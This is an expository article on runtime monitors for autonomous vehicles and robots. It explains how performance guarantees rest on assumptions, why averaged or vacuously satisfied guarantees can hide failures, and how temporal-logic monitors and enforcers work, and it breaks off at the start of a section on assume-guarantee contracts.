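# Runtime performance monitors for autonomous systems, and the assumptions their specifications leave out

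## What a runtime monitor is and what a guarantee rests on

A runtime monitor is a program that reads observations from a running system and outputs a verdict about a stated condition. Engineers attach monitors to autonomous systems such as driverless cars and drones to find out whether a performance guarantee still holds. A performance guarantee is a falsifiable claim about how well or how safely a system will do its task, not about how fast it computes. For example, a guarantee might state that a car will stay more than ten metres behind the vehicle in front, or that a drone will land within a metre of its mark on 95 landings out of 100.

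Engineers derive such guarantees before deployment, by testing the system or proving properties of it. A monitor is useful because a guarantee can still fail in operation even when the tests and the proof are sound.

### Why tests and proofs leave a gap

Testing means giving the system a finite number of inputs and examining the results. The input is everything the system receives from outside during a run: sensor readings, its starting state and its surroundings. Even if a car brakes in time in ten thousand trials, engineers can't conclude anything about the next trial without a model, a mathematical description of how the car moves and how its surroundings behave. They need the model to establish that the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. Mitsch and Platzer argue in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) that without a model,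 neither tests nor proofs establish anything beyond the cases actually tried.

Proof covers far more cases. In model checking, a program works through every possible run of a model and looks for one that breaks a requirement. In theorem proving, people or software prove mathematically that the model meets the requirement. Either way, the result is about the model. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler lists what must be true for such a result to settle whether the system itself behaves acceptably. The model must be very faithful to the system, the formal requirements must correctly separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and the system must be small enough for the computation to finish. He thinks very few systems with physical parts have both a faithful model and complete requirements. Software is unusual in having a chain of exact models from the programming language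 down to the transistors. Models of an engine are useful approximations, and no engineer has a list that sorts every possible behaviour of an aeroplane into good and bad.

A proof about a component usually assumes something about its environment, the part of the world that affects the outcome but that the system does not control. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody can confirm these assumptions until the actual environment is settled, and by then the proof is finished. In their approach, engineers prove the guarantee in advance, subject to its assumptions, and a monitor checks those assumptions after deployment.

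Machine learning has widened the gap. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that design, testing and verification each supply evidence about vehicles and robots that contain large neural networks, but that none of them can guarantee such a system will encounter only situations its designers anticipated. The reasons it gives include incomplete models, uncertain perception and distribution shift, a difference between the situations the system encounters in use and those from which engineers derived the guarantee.

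A monitor observes the real system as it runs. It needs no model of the system's internals, and it takes much less computation than model checking because it decides whether one finite record meets a requirement, rather than whether all possible runs do. However, it gives no verdict on runs that have not occurred. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, use the phrase "testing forever" for a monitor that stays in the finished product.

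### Where the idea came from

In a loose sense, monitors are as old as the fuel gauge, as Maler remarks, and computer security has had a "reference monitor" since 1972. The kind of monitor that matters for performance guarantees came from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system's users need from it. In 1995 Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather argued for monitoring requirements after a system is delivered. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) takes up their point that the facts about the world that designers relied on may change, and that sometimes the implementation is wrong. A workshop founded in 2001 gave the wider field its name, runtime verification. Researchers in the field still disagree about how "verification" differs from "monitoring", according to Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*.

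Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, brought the idea to certification, the judgement that deploying a system in a given context poses no unacceptable risk. Certifiers had traditionally wanted all the evidence before deployment, and Rushby proposed leaving part of it to monitors. He asked engineers to write their safety argument as a theorem,

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement R follows from the design S together with the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. Once an assumption is a line in a theorem, engineers can ask what would make it false and what would happen then, and in some cases they can have a program check it during operation. Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software. Some would come from oversights and others from circumstances that nobody foresaw. Others again would come from what he calls software ageing, where the program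 stays the same while the world around it changes. He rested this on experience and a few aircraft incidents, not on a count of failures.

### Traces, specifications and verdicts

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the parts of a monitor with a simulated cruise control system, in which a car follows another travelling at a steady 50 km/h. The specification is the designers' precise statement of what the system must do and under what conditions. Here it comes down to one requirement, that the gap stay above 10 m. The car starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s. A faulty controller commands it to accelerate after one, two and three seconds, hold its speed after six, and accelerate again after nine. Without intervention, the gap falls below 10 m.

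The trace is the sequence of observations recorded during a run, here the readings of gap, speed and acceleration. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". A monitor for the cruise control could check each gap reading and output "violated" at the first one below 10 m.

Before that moment, the right verdict is "inconclusive". Leucker and Schallhart say a monitor should output "satisfied" or "violated" only when no continuation of the run could overturn the verdict. Because the next reading might always bring the gap below 10 m, this monitor can never output "satisfied" while the car is still driving. Bollig (2026) adds in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that a monitor usually receives only part of what happens, and two runs that differ in an important respect may produce identical observations. Bartocci and colleagues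 count deciding what goes into the trace as part of writing the specification, because that decision limits which requirements the specification can express.

A monitor cannot change a system's behaviour by itself. In a common arrangement, a high-performing main controller runs the system until the monitor raises an alarm. A fallback then takes over, which is a simpler controller, such as one for emergency braking or hovering, that engineers have been able to verify as safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the main controller was a person. A student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft's automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled out of the dive.

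### From the model to the road

A hypothetical self-driving car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes act half a second after it detects an obstacle, and in that time it covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. The brakes then slow it at 8 m/s². A vehicle braking from speed v at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it stops, so the car needs another 400/16 = 25 m. The total is 35 m, so the designers guarantee that the car will stop in time for any obstacle it detects at least 35 m away.

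The arithmetic is correct for a point moving along a line, but it doesn't establish that a 1.5-tonne car will do the same. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of 104 research papers, gives the two claims different names. An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property of a model m and the data x that went into it, such as training sets and calibration logs. An operational guarantee, G, is a falsifiable statement about a real system w in its environment e. For the invented car, m is the stopping formula and x is the set of measurements from which the designers took 0.5 s and 8 m/s². The real system w is one particular car, and e is whatever it meets on its journey.

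Assumptions connect the two. In Li and colleagues' definition an assumption A is a condition on all four things at once, u = (w, e, m, x), and it enters this implication:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The formula means that if the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system in its environment satisfies the operational guarantee. The car's designers assume, among other things, that it goes no faster than 20 m/s and that its brakes act within half a second.

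An assumption has to be a statement that could turn out false. Li and colleagues left "the environment behaves reasonably" out of their survey because nothing would count as a violation of it. "No distribution shift", the claim that observations in use follow the same distribution as the data x, meets their standard because statistical tests can show it to be false.

A system can still succeed when an assumption behind its guarantee is false. Suppose the car is doing 21 m/s when it detects an obstacle 80 m away. This violates an assumption, so the argument that the car will stop in time no longer applies, although it will very probably stop with room to spare. Rushby makes the same point about alarms, observing that a violated assumption need not mean that a failure is coming, since the run in progress may not depend on it.

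The contrapositive of the implication is more informative. If the calculation is right and the car still hits something it detected at 40 m, then some assumption was false, possibly one that nobody wrote down. The implication holds only if A contains every condition needed for the model's result to hold on the road. An unstated assumption is one of these conditions that is missing from the specification.

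### What a monitor can watch

The most direct monitor checks the outcome, whether G itself holds. For the invented car, a program can log each emergency stop and check whether the car came to rest before it reached the obstacle. A verdict of "violated" is then certain, but it comes too late to help. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken any rule against hitting walls. They separate the states that are acceptable now from the smaller set of states in which the system can still stay acceptable. The invented car, at 20 m/s with an obstacle first detected at 30 m, is already outside that smaller set because, by the designers' formula, it will still be moving at about 9 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. A useful outcome monitor raises its alarm at that point, before the impact.

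Rushby sees little benefit in monitoring whether individual software units in aircraft meet their detailed requirements, because developers already test the units so thoroughly that they nearly always do. Problems tend to appear in the system as a whole while each unit still meets its own requirements, so he would take the conditions to monitor from the system's safety argument.

A monitor can instead watch the conditions on which the guarantee rests, the A in the implication. For the invented car, it can raise an alarm at 25 m/s even with no obstacle in sight, because the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 52 m at that speed. The warning comes early, but some alarms will occur in runs that would have ended well. Some conditions also cannot be checked at runtime. Zheng and colleagues note that a property may depend on a physical state that no sensor measures or on future behaviour,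 or may take too long to compute while the vehicle is moving. Even when a condition can be checked, Sokolsky and colleagues found that the software library that passes inputs to a component can change their format, so before deployment they prove that each alarm would correspond to a real violation.

Some guarantees are about rates, and a monitor has to check these against the record of past performance. Suppose the designers had claimed only that the car stops within 35 m in at least 99 per cent of emergency stops. One stop of 38 m would not refute this claim, but forty such stops in a thousand would be four times the number it allows, and very hard to explain by chance. A monitor for this claim therefore has to count failures over many stops and compare their rate with the 1 per cent allowed. The observed rate is a guide to the next stop only if that stop resembles the earlier ones.

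Rushby instead uses past behaviour to determine what is normal. His anomaly monitor learns from tests which paths a program's execution usually follows, and raises an alarm when the program leaves them. The cause may be a real error or just a situation that nobody tested. When an untested situation is more likely, he suggests logging the event rather than starting a repair.

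## How a guarantee can depend on the input

The invented car's two guarantees depend on the input in different ways. The guarantee that it will stop for obstacles at least 35 m away applies to each run at speeds up to 20 m/s, whereas the 99 per cent guarantee applies to its emergency stops as a group.

Let z be what the designers record about the input to a run, such as the car's speed, the distance to the obstacle and the road surface. Two runs with the same z can end differently, because no record captures everything that affects the outcome. Let p(z) be the probability that a run with input z succeeds.

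### Four forms of guarantee

A guarantee can cover every input in a stated set. In the strict version, every run with an input in the set succeeds. In a weaker version, the probability of success, p(z), is at least some fixed level, such as 95 per cent, for each input z in the set. Safety guarantees are often limited to a set in this way. Li and colleagues found that many of those in their survey hold only for certain starting conditions. To check the strict version, a monitor has to measure whether the input was in the set and whether the run succeeded. The weaker version is much harder to check, because a single run doesn't reveal a success rate and the car may meet an exact combination of speed, distance and surface only once.

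The promised level can also vary with the input. By the designers' formula, the car needs v/2 + v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, which is about 11 m at 10 m/s, 35 m at 20 m/s and 71 m at 30 m/s. They could guarantee a stop within this distance from any speed up to 30 m/s. Control theorists use a similar guarantee, called input-to-state stability, which limits how far a system strays from its target by an amount that grows with the disturbance acting on it. To check such a guarantee, a monitor must measure the input accurately enough to work out which level applies. If the speedometer reads 18 m/s when the car is doing 20, the monitor will set the limit at 29 m and raise a false alarm over a stop of 34 m, which is within the correct limit of 35 m.

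An average guarantee states that the average of p(z), weighted by how often each input occurs, is at least 95 per cent. Software engineers call these frequencies the operational profile. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) similarly define a neural network's error as its chance of misclassifying an input drawn from the profile, and equate it with the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. A monitor has to count successes and also check that inputs still occur with the assumed frequencies.

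Finally, designers can promise an average within each of several groups, such as at least 95 per cent on dry roads and at least 95 per cent on wet ones. A monitor then has to assign every run to its group and keep a separate count for each group. Results for rare groups build up slowly. A group that accounts for one run in a hundred yields about ten results in a thousand runs.

### What an average can hide

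Suppose 90 per cent of the car's emergency stops happen on dry roads, where it stops in time 99 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent happen on wet roads, where it stops in time only 59 per cent of the time. The average is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.891 + 0.059 = 0.95

A guarantee that 95 per cent of stops succeed on average can hold even when two in five stops on wet roads fail. A monitor that counts all stops together would not raise an alarm. If it counted stops on wet roads separately, it would detect the problem within a few dozen wet stops.

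The average also changes with the weather. In a month when 30 per cent of stops happen on wet roads, the same car averages 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.59 = 0.87, even though its performance on each surface is unchanged.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, measured a gap of this kind in a spam filter. The filter could answer "spam", "email", both or neither, and Vovk set it to leave out the right answer about 5 per cent of the time. Averaged over eight random splits of the data, it left out the right answer for 5.75 per cent of messages. The rate was 6.70 per cent for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86 per cent for messages with many. The gap was wider between actual spam, at 9.06 per cent, and genuine email, at 3.64 per cent.

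A high average success rate limits how many inputs can fail often. If more than 10 per cent of inputs failed over half the time, they alone would raise the overall failure rate above 5 per cent. A 95 per cent average therefore means that at least 90 per cent of inputs succeed at least half the time. Colombo (2026) proves the general rule for prediction methods in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. If the average failure rate is at most α, then at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have a success rate of at least 1 − α/δ. When α is 5 per cent, the rule cannot give any information for a δ of 5 per cent or less, because a system that always fails on 5 per cent of inputs and never on the rest also averages 95 per cent.

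### Why data alone cannot give a guarantee at each input

Vovk, adapting a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that data alone, however much there is, cannot support a useful guarantee of 95 per cent at each individual input.

The proof is about prediction sets. A method receives n past runs, each with its input and outcome, and then a new input. It outputs a set of possible outcomes, such as "a stopping distance between 31 and 36 m", and succeeds if the set contains the true outcome. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can succeed 95 per cent of the time on average over inputs. The distribution of runs can be unknown, but the new run must come from the same distribution as the old ones. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why this average guarantee may not be enough, using the example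 of a doctor whose predictions could be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25.

The stronger requirement is 95 per cent success at almost every individual input, again whatever the distribution. Vovk's theorem applies to inputs whose exact value has probability zero, such as a speed measured with unlimited precision. At almost all of these inputs, any method that meets the requirement must output an infinitely long set at least 95 per cent of the time. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove a version for outcomes with a limited range, in which the set must fill at least 95 per cent of that range on average. If engineers know only that the car stops within 200 m, the set must cover at least 190 m on average. A method that ignores the data could do as well by answering "anywhere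 from 0 to 200 m" 95 per cent of the time and giving an empty set otherwise.

Vovk's proof compares two worlds that nobody could tell apart from the data. Suppose that in the first world, for speeds in some range, a method outputs a short set more than 5 per cent of the time. Within that range is a narrower one, say between 17.310 and 17.311 m/s, that the past runs almost certainly miss. The second world is identical except that stopping distances in this narrow range vary over an enormous interval. The past runs look the same in both worlds, so the method still outputs a short set more than 5 per cent of the time. In the second world, a short set nearly always misses the true distance. The method therefore fails more than 5 per cent of the time in the narrow range, which contradicts a guarantee that had to hold in every world. Tibshirani and colleagues simplify the argument by changing the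 outcomes at a single exact input, which the past runs have no chance of containing.

No real car behaves as in the second world, and designers can get around the limit by assuming that theirs won't. For example, Tibshirani and colleagues show that the standard prediction interval is valid at every input if outcomes follow a straight line plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The stopping formula likewise gives a distance for every speed from a handful of measurements, because it assumes how a braking car moves. But the guarantee then depends on the assumption. Vovk notes that no such assumption is needed for inputs that recur exactly. For instance, a warehouse robot that always starts from one of a dozen docks can build up a separate record for each dock.

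Asking only for an estimate of p(z) with a margin of error doesn't help. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers methods that make no assumptions about the distribution and output an interval that contains p(z) with 95 per cent probability, on average over inputs. Suppose the true success rate is 95 per cent at every input. By Barber's formula, the intervals must still be at least 0.5 wide on average, however many runs the method uses. Since no exact input occurs twice, the data would look the same if 5 per cent of inputs always failed and the rest never did, or if 10 per cent failed half the time and the rest never did, so the intervals have to allow for all these possibilities.

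### Guarantees for groups and for stated shifts

One compromise is to promise 95 per cent success within every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of inputs, including groups that nobody has thought of. Barber and colleagues point out that a crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5 per cent on average. Failures then make up at most 0.5 per cent of runs, so even if they all fell within one tenth of the inputs, they would be only 5 per cent of that tenth. The paper's main theorem is that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method that keeps this promise can produce prediction sets that are essentially smaller on average. Covering every possible group is difficult because some groups will consist largely of the runs with extreme outcomes.

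Designers can get more useful guarantees by defining the groups in advance. Vovk sets the method's threshold separately for each category, using only past examples from that category, which guarantees the error rate within each one. In the spam experiment, separate thresholds for spam and genuine email brought the error rates to 5.15 and 5.10 per cent. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples, so designers would need about 5,000 past runs to include a group that accounts for one run in fifty.

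These categories cannot overlap, but a real emergency stop can happen at night, on a wet road and on a hill all at once. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles overlapping groups by treating each group as a shift in the mix of inputs. It starts from the fact that a success rate of exactly 95 per cent at every input is equivalent to an average of 95 per cent under every possible reweighting of the inputs. One reweighting might represent a rainier month, and another might put nearly all the weight on a single speed.

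No useful method can cover every reweighting, so designers choose a limited family. If they build the family from a finite number of basic weightings, the method guarantees a 95 per cent success rate under every shift in it. A simpler version guarantees at least 95 per cent in each group, and Gibbs and colleagues also bound how far the rate can exceed that. For example, with five groups and 4,999 past runs, the success rate in a group that makes up 10 per cent of inputs is between 95 and 96 per cent. For richer families, the method can only estimate the success rate under a given shift.

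*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that in its experiments this method produced prediction sets significantly larger, and so less precise, than optimal, partly because the guarantee is stronger. The guarantee covers only changes in how often each input occurs. If the brakes wear out, the same input leads to a different outcome, and the guarantee no longer applies. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to changes in the outcome for a given input, but again only within a class of shifts that the designers have stated.

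### When the condition of a guarantee is false

A guarantee for a stated set of inputs has the form "if A, then G". For the invented car, A is the condition that its speed is at most 20 m/s and the obstacle is at least 35 m away, and G is that it stops in time. Logicians count such a statement as false only when A is true and G is false, so it is true whenever A is false, even if the car does not stop in time. They call this vacuous satisfaction.

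| What happens | A | G | "If A, then G" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 m/s, the car stops for an obstacle 40 m away | true | true | true |
| At 20 m/s, it hits an obstacle 40 m away | true | false | false |
| At 30 m/s, it stops for an obstacle 100 m away | false | true | true |
| At 30 m/s, it hits an obstacle 40 m away | false | false | true |

In the last case the car is still travelling at about 22 m/s (80 km/h) when it hits the obstacle, and a monitor of the whole implication outputs "satisfied". The verdict is logically correct, since the designers promised nothing at 30 m/s, but it does not show whether the car was safe. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 emergency stops, all for obstacles at least 35 m away. In 200 of them the car is going faster than 20 m/s, and 60 of those 200 end in a collision. If the guarantee holds in the other 800, the monitor reports 1,000 successes out of 1,000. Speeding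 can raise this score but never lower it, because the implication is true whenever the car exceeds 20 m/s.

An average guarantee can hide failures in the same way. The car's success rate fell to 87 per cent in the wet month, but it would still average 95 per cent if the usual mix of roads returned.

Monitors therefore need to give separate verdicts on A and G. For the same fleet, the monitors would report 200 violations of A and 60 of G, and engineers could see that all the collisions happened at speeds the guarantee didn't cover. The engineers would then know to limit the cars' speed or work out a guarantee for higher speeds. If the collisions had happened while A was true, they would need to look for an error in the model or a missing assumption. The 140 fast stops without a collision are not evidence for the guarantee, because it didn't apply to them.

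With separate verdicts, a monitor of A can also warn that the car is speeding before any obstacle appears. A monitor of the implication cannot give this warning, because the implication is true whenever the car is speeding.

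## Checking a run against a written specification

A monitor can only check a requirement that designers have put into a form a program can evaluate. Take the requirement that a delivery robot keep at least 2 m from obstacles. Let d be the distance in metres from the robot's outer edge to the nearest obstacle its sensors report. At every reading the condition d ≥ 2 is either true or false, and the requirement becomes

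G (d ≥ 2)

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, is a language for statements about the order of events. Its operator G means "always", and F means "eventually", that is, now or at some later point. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q happens at some point and that p is true at every point before it. LTL also has the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→). The requirement that every request is eventually served is written G (request → F served).

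The English sentence about the robot left several questions open, such as whether people count as obstacles and whether the rule applies while the robot is docking. The designers answer these questions when they write the formula. If they answer them wrongly, the monitor will check the wrong requirement as exactly as it would have checked the right one.

### Three verdicts

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a monitor has only seen the run so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define the verdict by considering every way the run could continue:

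- The verdict is "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula.
- It is "false" if no continuation does.
- Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

Their example is a C++ program that must not start a parallel thread before it has finished initialising. The formula is ¬spawn U init. The verdict is inconclusive until one of the two events happens. If the program starts a thread first, the verdict is false, and if it finishes initialising first, the verdict is true whatever happens afterwards. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to choose one at the start, with no evidence for either.

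Software can build such a monitor from the formula automatically. It first constructs two automata, which are simple machines that move between a finite number of states as they read events. One tracks whether the run can still go on to satisfy the formula, and the other whether it can still go on to violate it. While both outcomes remain possible, the verdict is inconclusive. When only one remains, the verdict is true or false. (If engineers add a model of the system, both can become impossible, and Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *NuRV*, give this case a fourth verdict, "out of model".)

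The software then merges the two automata into one machine with as few states as possible. The machine for the thread example has three states, one for each verdict. The robot's machine has two: it starts in "inconclusive" and moves permanently to "false" at the first reading below 2 m. Both machines reach a verdict at the earliest reading that justifies one. Long formulas can be a problem because, in the worst case, the number of states grows as an exponential of an exponential of the formula's length. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential by doing part of the construction while the monitor runs, so that it handles only states the run could have reached.

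### Requirements that no monitor can settle

A monitor can refute "never collide", or G ¬collision, but can never confirm it, as with the cruise control's rule about the gap. A formula is called a safety property if every violation of it shows up within a finite time. "The robot eventually docks", or F docked, is confirmed as soon as the robot docks, but no amount of waiting can refute it.

The verdict on "every request is eventually served" is always inconclusive, because any finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies the formula or in a way that violates it. If the robot has left a request unserved for an hour, it could still serve that request and every later one, and if it has served every request so far, the next one might wait forever.

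Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict of true or false. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly traces. The formula about requests is not monitorable, because every trace is ugly. Designers can repair it by adding a deadline. "Every request is served within five seconds" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation as soon as a request has gone five seconds without service.

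Monitorability only ensures that a verdict always remains possible. One of Bollig's examples has the form F p ∨ G r, where ∨ means "or". For the robot, it could state that the robot eventually docks or its battery always stays above 20 per cent. This formula is monitorable because, after any trace, the robot could still dock and make it true. But if the robot never docks, the monitor outputs "inconclusive" forever, whether the formula is true because the battery stays above 20 per cent or false because it doesn't. With a safety property, endless inconclusive verdicts would at least mean that the system never violated it.

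A formula that is not monitorable can still be useful on some runs. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, consider a formula that allows two kinds of run. In one, a first event must eventually lead to a second, which a monitor can confirm. In the other, an event must recur forever, which a monitor cannot confirm. Their partial monitor checks whether it can still reach a state with a definite verdict, and stops when it can't. They propose it for machines with little spare memory and computing power, and illustrate it with a rover that inspects a nuclear facility.

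### Measuring the margin

A robot that passes 2.01 m from a wall and one that stays 6 m away both satisfy G (d ≥ 2), but signal temporal logic (STL) can distinguish them. STL extends LTL with conditions on measured quantities and with time limits, so that F[0,5] means "at some point in the next five seconds". Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas proposed giving temporal formulas a number, the robustness score, instead of true or false, and researchers later adapted the idea to STL. A positive score means the trace satisfies the formula, a negative score means the trace violates it, and a score of zero does not determine which.

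The score of a formula comes from the scores of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness score at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| ¬φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| φ → ψ | the larger of minus the score of φ and the score of ψ |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest score of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest score of φ from t + a to t + b |

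The "until" operator, written φ U ψ, combines these rules. For each moment at which ψ might come true, the monitor takes the smaller of ψ's score at that moment and φ's lowest score before it. Its score is the largest of these results.

Suppose the robot's first three distance readings are 6, 3.5 and 2.4 m. Against the 2 m limit they score 4, 1.5 and 0.4. The operator G takes the lowest, so the trace scores 0.4. If the next reading is 1.8 m, it scores −0.2, and so does the whole trace:

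min(4, 1.5, 0.4, −0.2) = −0.2

No later reading can raise the score. The three-valued verdict is inconclusive for the first three readings and false from the fourth on. The score also gives a warning, falling from 4 to 0.4 before the violation.

A score of 0.4 means that every reading could have been almost 0.4 m lower without breaking the rule. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 m, the robot may have come closer than 2 m. It may also have done so between readings, since at one reading per second it could move from 2.4 m to 1.9 m and back before the next reading.

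Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that turns STL formulas into monitors for robots and simulated control systems. Its slowest version takes about half a millisecond per reading, but the formula itself is a bigger source of delay. To score the requirement that every request in the next ten seconds receives a grant within five seconds, the monitor needs fifteen seconds of readings, since a request may come at the end of the ten. The library rewrites such a formula as one about the past and gives the score fifteen seconds late. Other monitors predict the missing readings, so the accuracy of their scores depends on the prediction.

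### Separating inputs from outputs

The usual score can mislead when a guarantee holds only for some inputs. Consider emergency stops by the invented car for obstacles at least 35 m away, so that the only remaining condition is a speed of at most 20 m/s. Let v be the car's speed when it detects the obstacle, and let m be the distance left in front of it when it stops. In a simulation, engineers can let the car roll on through the obstacle and record m as a negative number. The guarantee is

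(v ≤ 20) → (m > 0)

and by the rules above its score is the larger of v − 20 and m. A car that hits an obstacle at 30 m/s scores at least 10, and one that does so at 40 m/s scores at least 20. The more the car breaks the speed condition, the better its score.

*Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) has designers declare which variables are inputs and which are outputs. It replaces the usual robustness score, which treats inputs and outputs alike, with two scores. Output robustness measures how far the output could change without changing the result, with the input held fixed. The monitor computes it by replacing the score of each condition on the input with +∞ if the condition is true and −∞ if it is false. Input vacuity measures how far the input could change and still determine the result, whatever the output. The monitor computes it by keeping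 the scores of the conditions on the input and setting the others to zero.

Three runs of the invented car show the difference, with v as the input and m as the output:

| Run | Usual score | Output robustness | Input vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s, stops 6 m short of the obstacle | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 18 m/s, needs 3 m more than it has | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| 30 m/s, needs 31 m more than it has | 10 | +∞ | 10 |

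In the second run, the usual score is −2 because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is driving 2 m/s faster, to the edge of the speed range the guarantee covers. Output robustness measures the 3 m by which the braking fell short. In the third run, the infinite score means that the car satisfied the guarantee vacuously, and the input vacuity of 10 means that its speed was 10 m/s outside the covered range. When vacuity is zero, the input alone did not determine the result, so the run counts as evidence for or against the guarantee.

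Ferrère and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated engine controller. After the driver moved the accelerator pedal by more than 10 degrees, the air-to-fuel ratio had to stay within 1 per cent of 14.7 for two seconds. One test moved the pedal by only 9.95 degrees. The usual score was 0.08, which looks like a narrow pass. But output robustness was infinite, which means the test never triggered the requirement, and input vacuity was 0.05, which means the pedal movement was 0.05 degrees too small to trigger it.

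The usual score also depends on the units. Engineers often use it to search for failures, by repeatedly changing the input to lower the score. When Ferrère and colleagues measured the pedal angle in degrees, the search found the same violation with the usual score as with output robustness. They then measured the angle in revolutions, which turned the 10-degree threshold into 0.028. The requirement was unchanged, but the usual score stayed at 0.028 for all 100 attempts, because the small numbers for the pedal now determined it. With output robustness, the search found a violation after 88 attempts.

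Output robustness and input vacuity depend on how designers classify variables as inputs or outputs. If the condition of a guarantee concerns the system's own output, such as "if the car is already braking", a run in which the car never brakes can have a finite output robustness and an input vacuity of zero. The run looks like evidence that the system meets the guarantee, even though the condition was never true. RTAMT implements these interface-aware scores alongside the usual robustness score.

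### What a verdict covers

Bauer and colleagues prove that their monitor's output always matches the definition of the three verdicts. A verdict of true or false is therefore certain, but only for one trace and the variables in the formula.

An experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues shows how much the choice of variables matters. They monitored a simulated household robot, Toyota's Human Support Robot, with one formula that forbade collisions and others for perception, path planning and motor control. When they made the planner produce a wrong path, the robot ran into a desk. The planner's score turned negative before the collision score did, and the perception and control scores stayed positive. This pattern pointed to the planner as the cause.

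The collision formula used the true positions of the robot and the furniture, which the simulator supplied. A robot in a real house has only its own estimates of these positions. If it failed to detect the desk, d would be the distance to the nearest obstacle it had detected, perhaps a wall 3 m away. The score for G (d ≥ 2) would then be 1, which is correct for the recorded trace, even as the robot hit the desk.

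### Correcting the run

A monitor can also intervene through runtime enforcement, in which a program called an enforcer sits between the controller and the machine and changes individual commands that would lead to a violation. Unlike a fallback, the enforcer leaves the main controller in charge.

Sarwar and colleagues built an enforcer for the simulated cruise control whose faulty controller let the gap to the car in front fall below 10 m. They wrote the requirement as a hybrid automaton, a model with a few driving modes and equations for how speed and distance change in each. For example, the car may accelerate only when the gap is above 100 m and must slow down once it falls to 70 m. The enforcer receives a command from the controller every second and uses the equations to calculate what will happen before the next one.

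The enforcer changed the faulty run in three ways. The controller's first command to accelerate came after one second, at a gap of about 99 m, and the enforcer delayed it by 0.29 seconds until the gap reached 100 m. Later it suppressed another command to accelerate, at a gap of 79 m. It also inserted two commands of its own between the controller's, one at 5.22 seconds to hold the speed and one at 10.67 seconds to slow down. After 15 seconds the gap was still about 56 m. The enforcer responded to each command in less than 5 milliseconds on average.

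Sarwar and colleagues require an enforcer to be sound, meaning that its output always satisfies the requirement, and transparent, meaning that it changes nothing when the controller's commands are safe. Both are possible only if every permitted state has a command that leads to another permitted state. The rule "stay more than 10 m behind" doesn't meet this condition by itself. A car 10.5 m behind and closing at 5 m/s obeys the rule, but even if it brakes at 6 m/s² it needs about 2 m to stop closing and has only half a metre. The automaton includes driving modes to make the car slow down much earlier.

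Soundness also depends on the automaton's equations, which assume the car in front keeps a steady speed. If that car brakes, the gap shrinks faster than the equations predict, and the enforcer may insert its command too late.

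## Checking the assumptions behind a proof

A second monitor could check the enforcer's assumption about the car in front by estimating that car's speed from successive readings and raising an alarm when the speed changed. Engineers can add such a monitor to any guarantee they have proved. If they have proved that a guarantee G follows from assumptions A, the monitor only has to check A during the run, because the proof covers G.

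### Contracts with an alarm

Software engineers write a guarantee of this kind as a contract, A ⇒ G, where A describes acceptable inputs to a component and G describes what the component does with them. Sokolsky and colleagues add an alarm:

(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ alarm)

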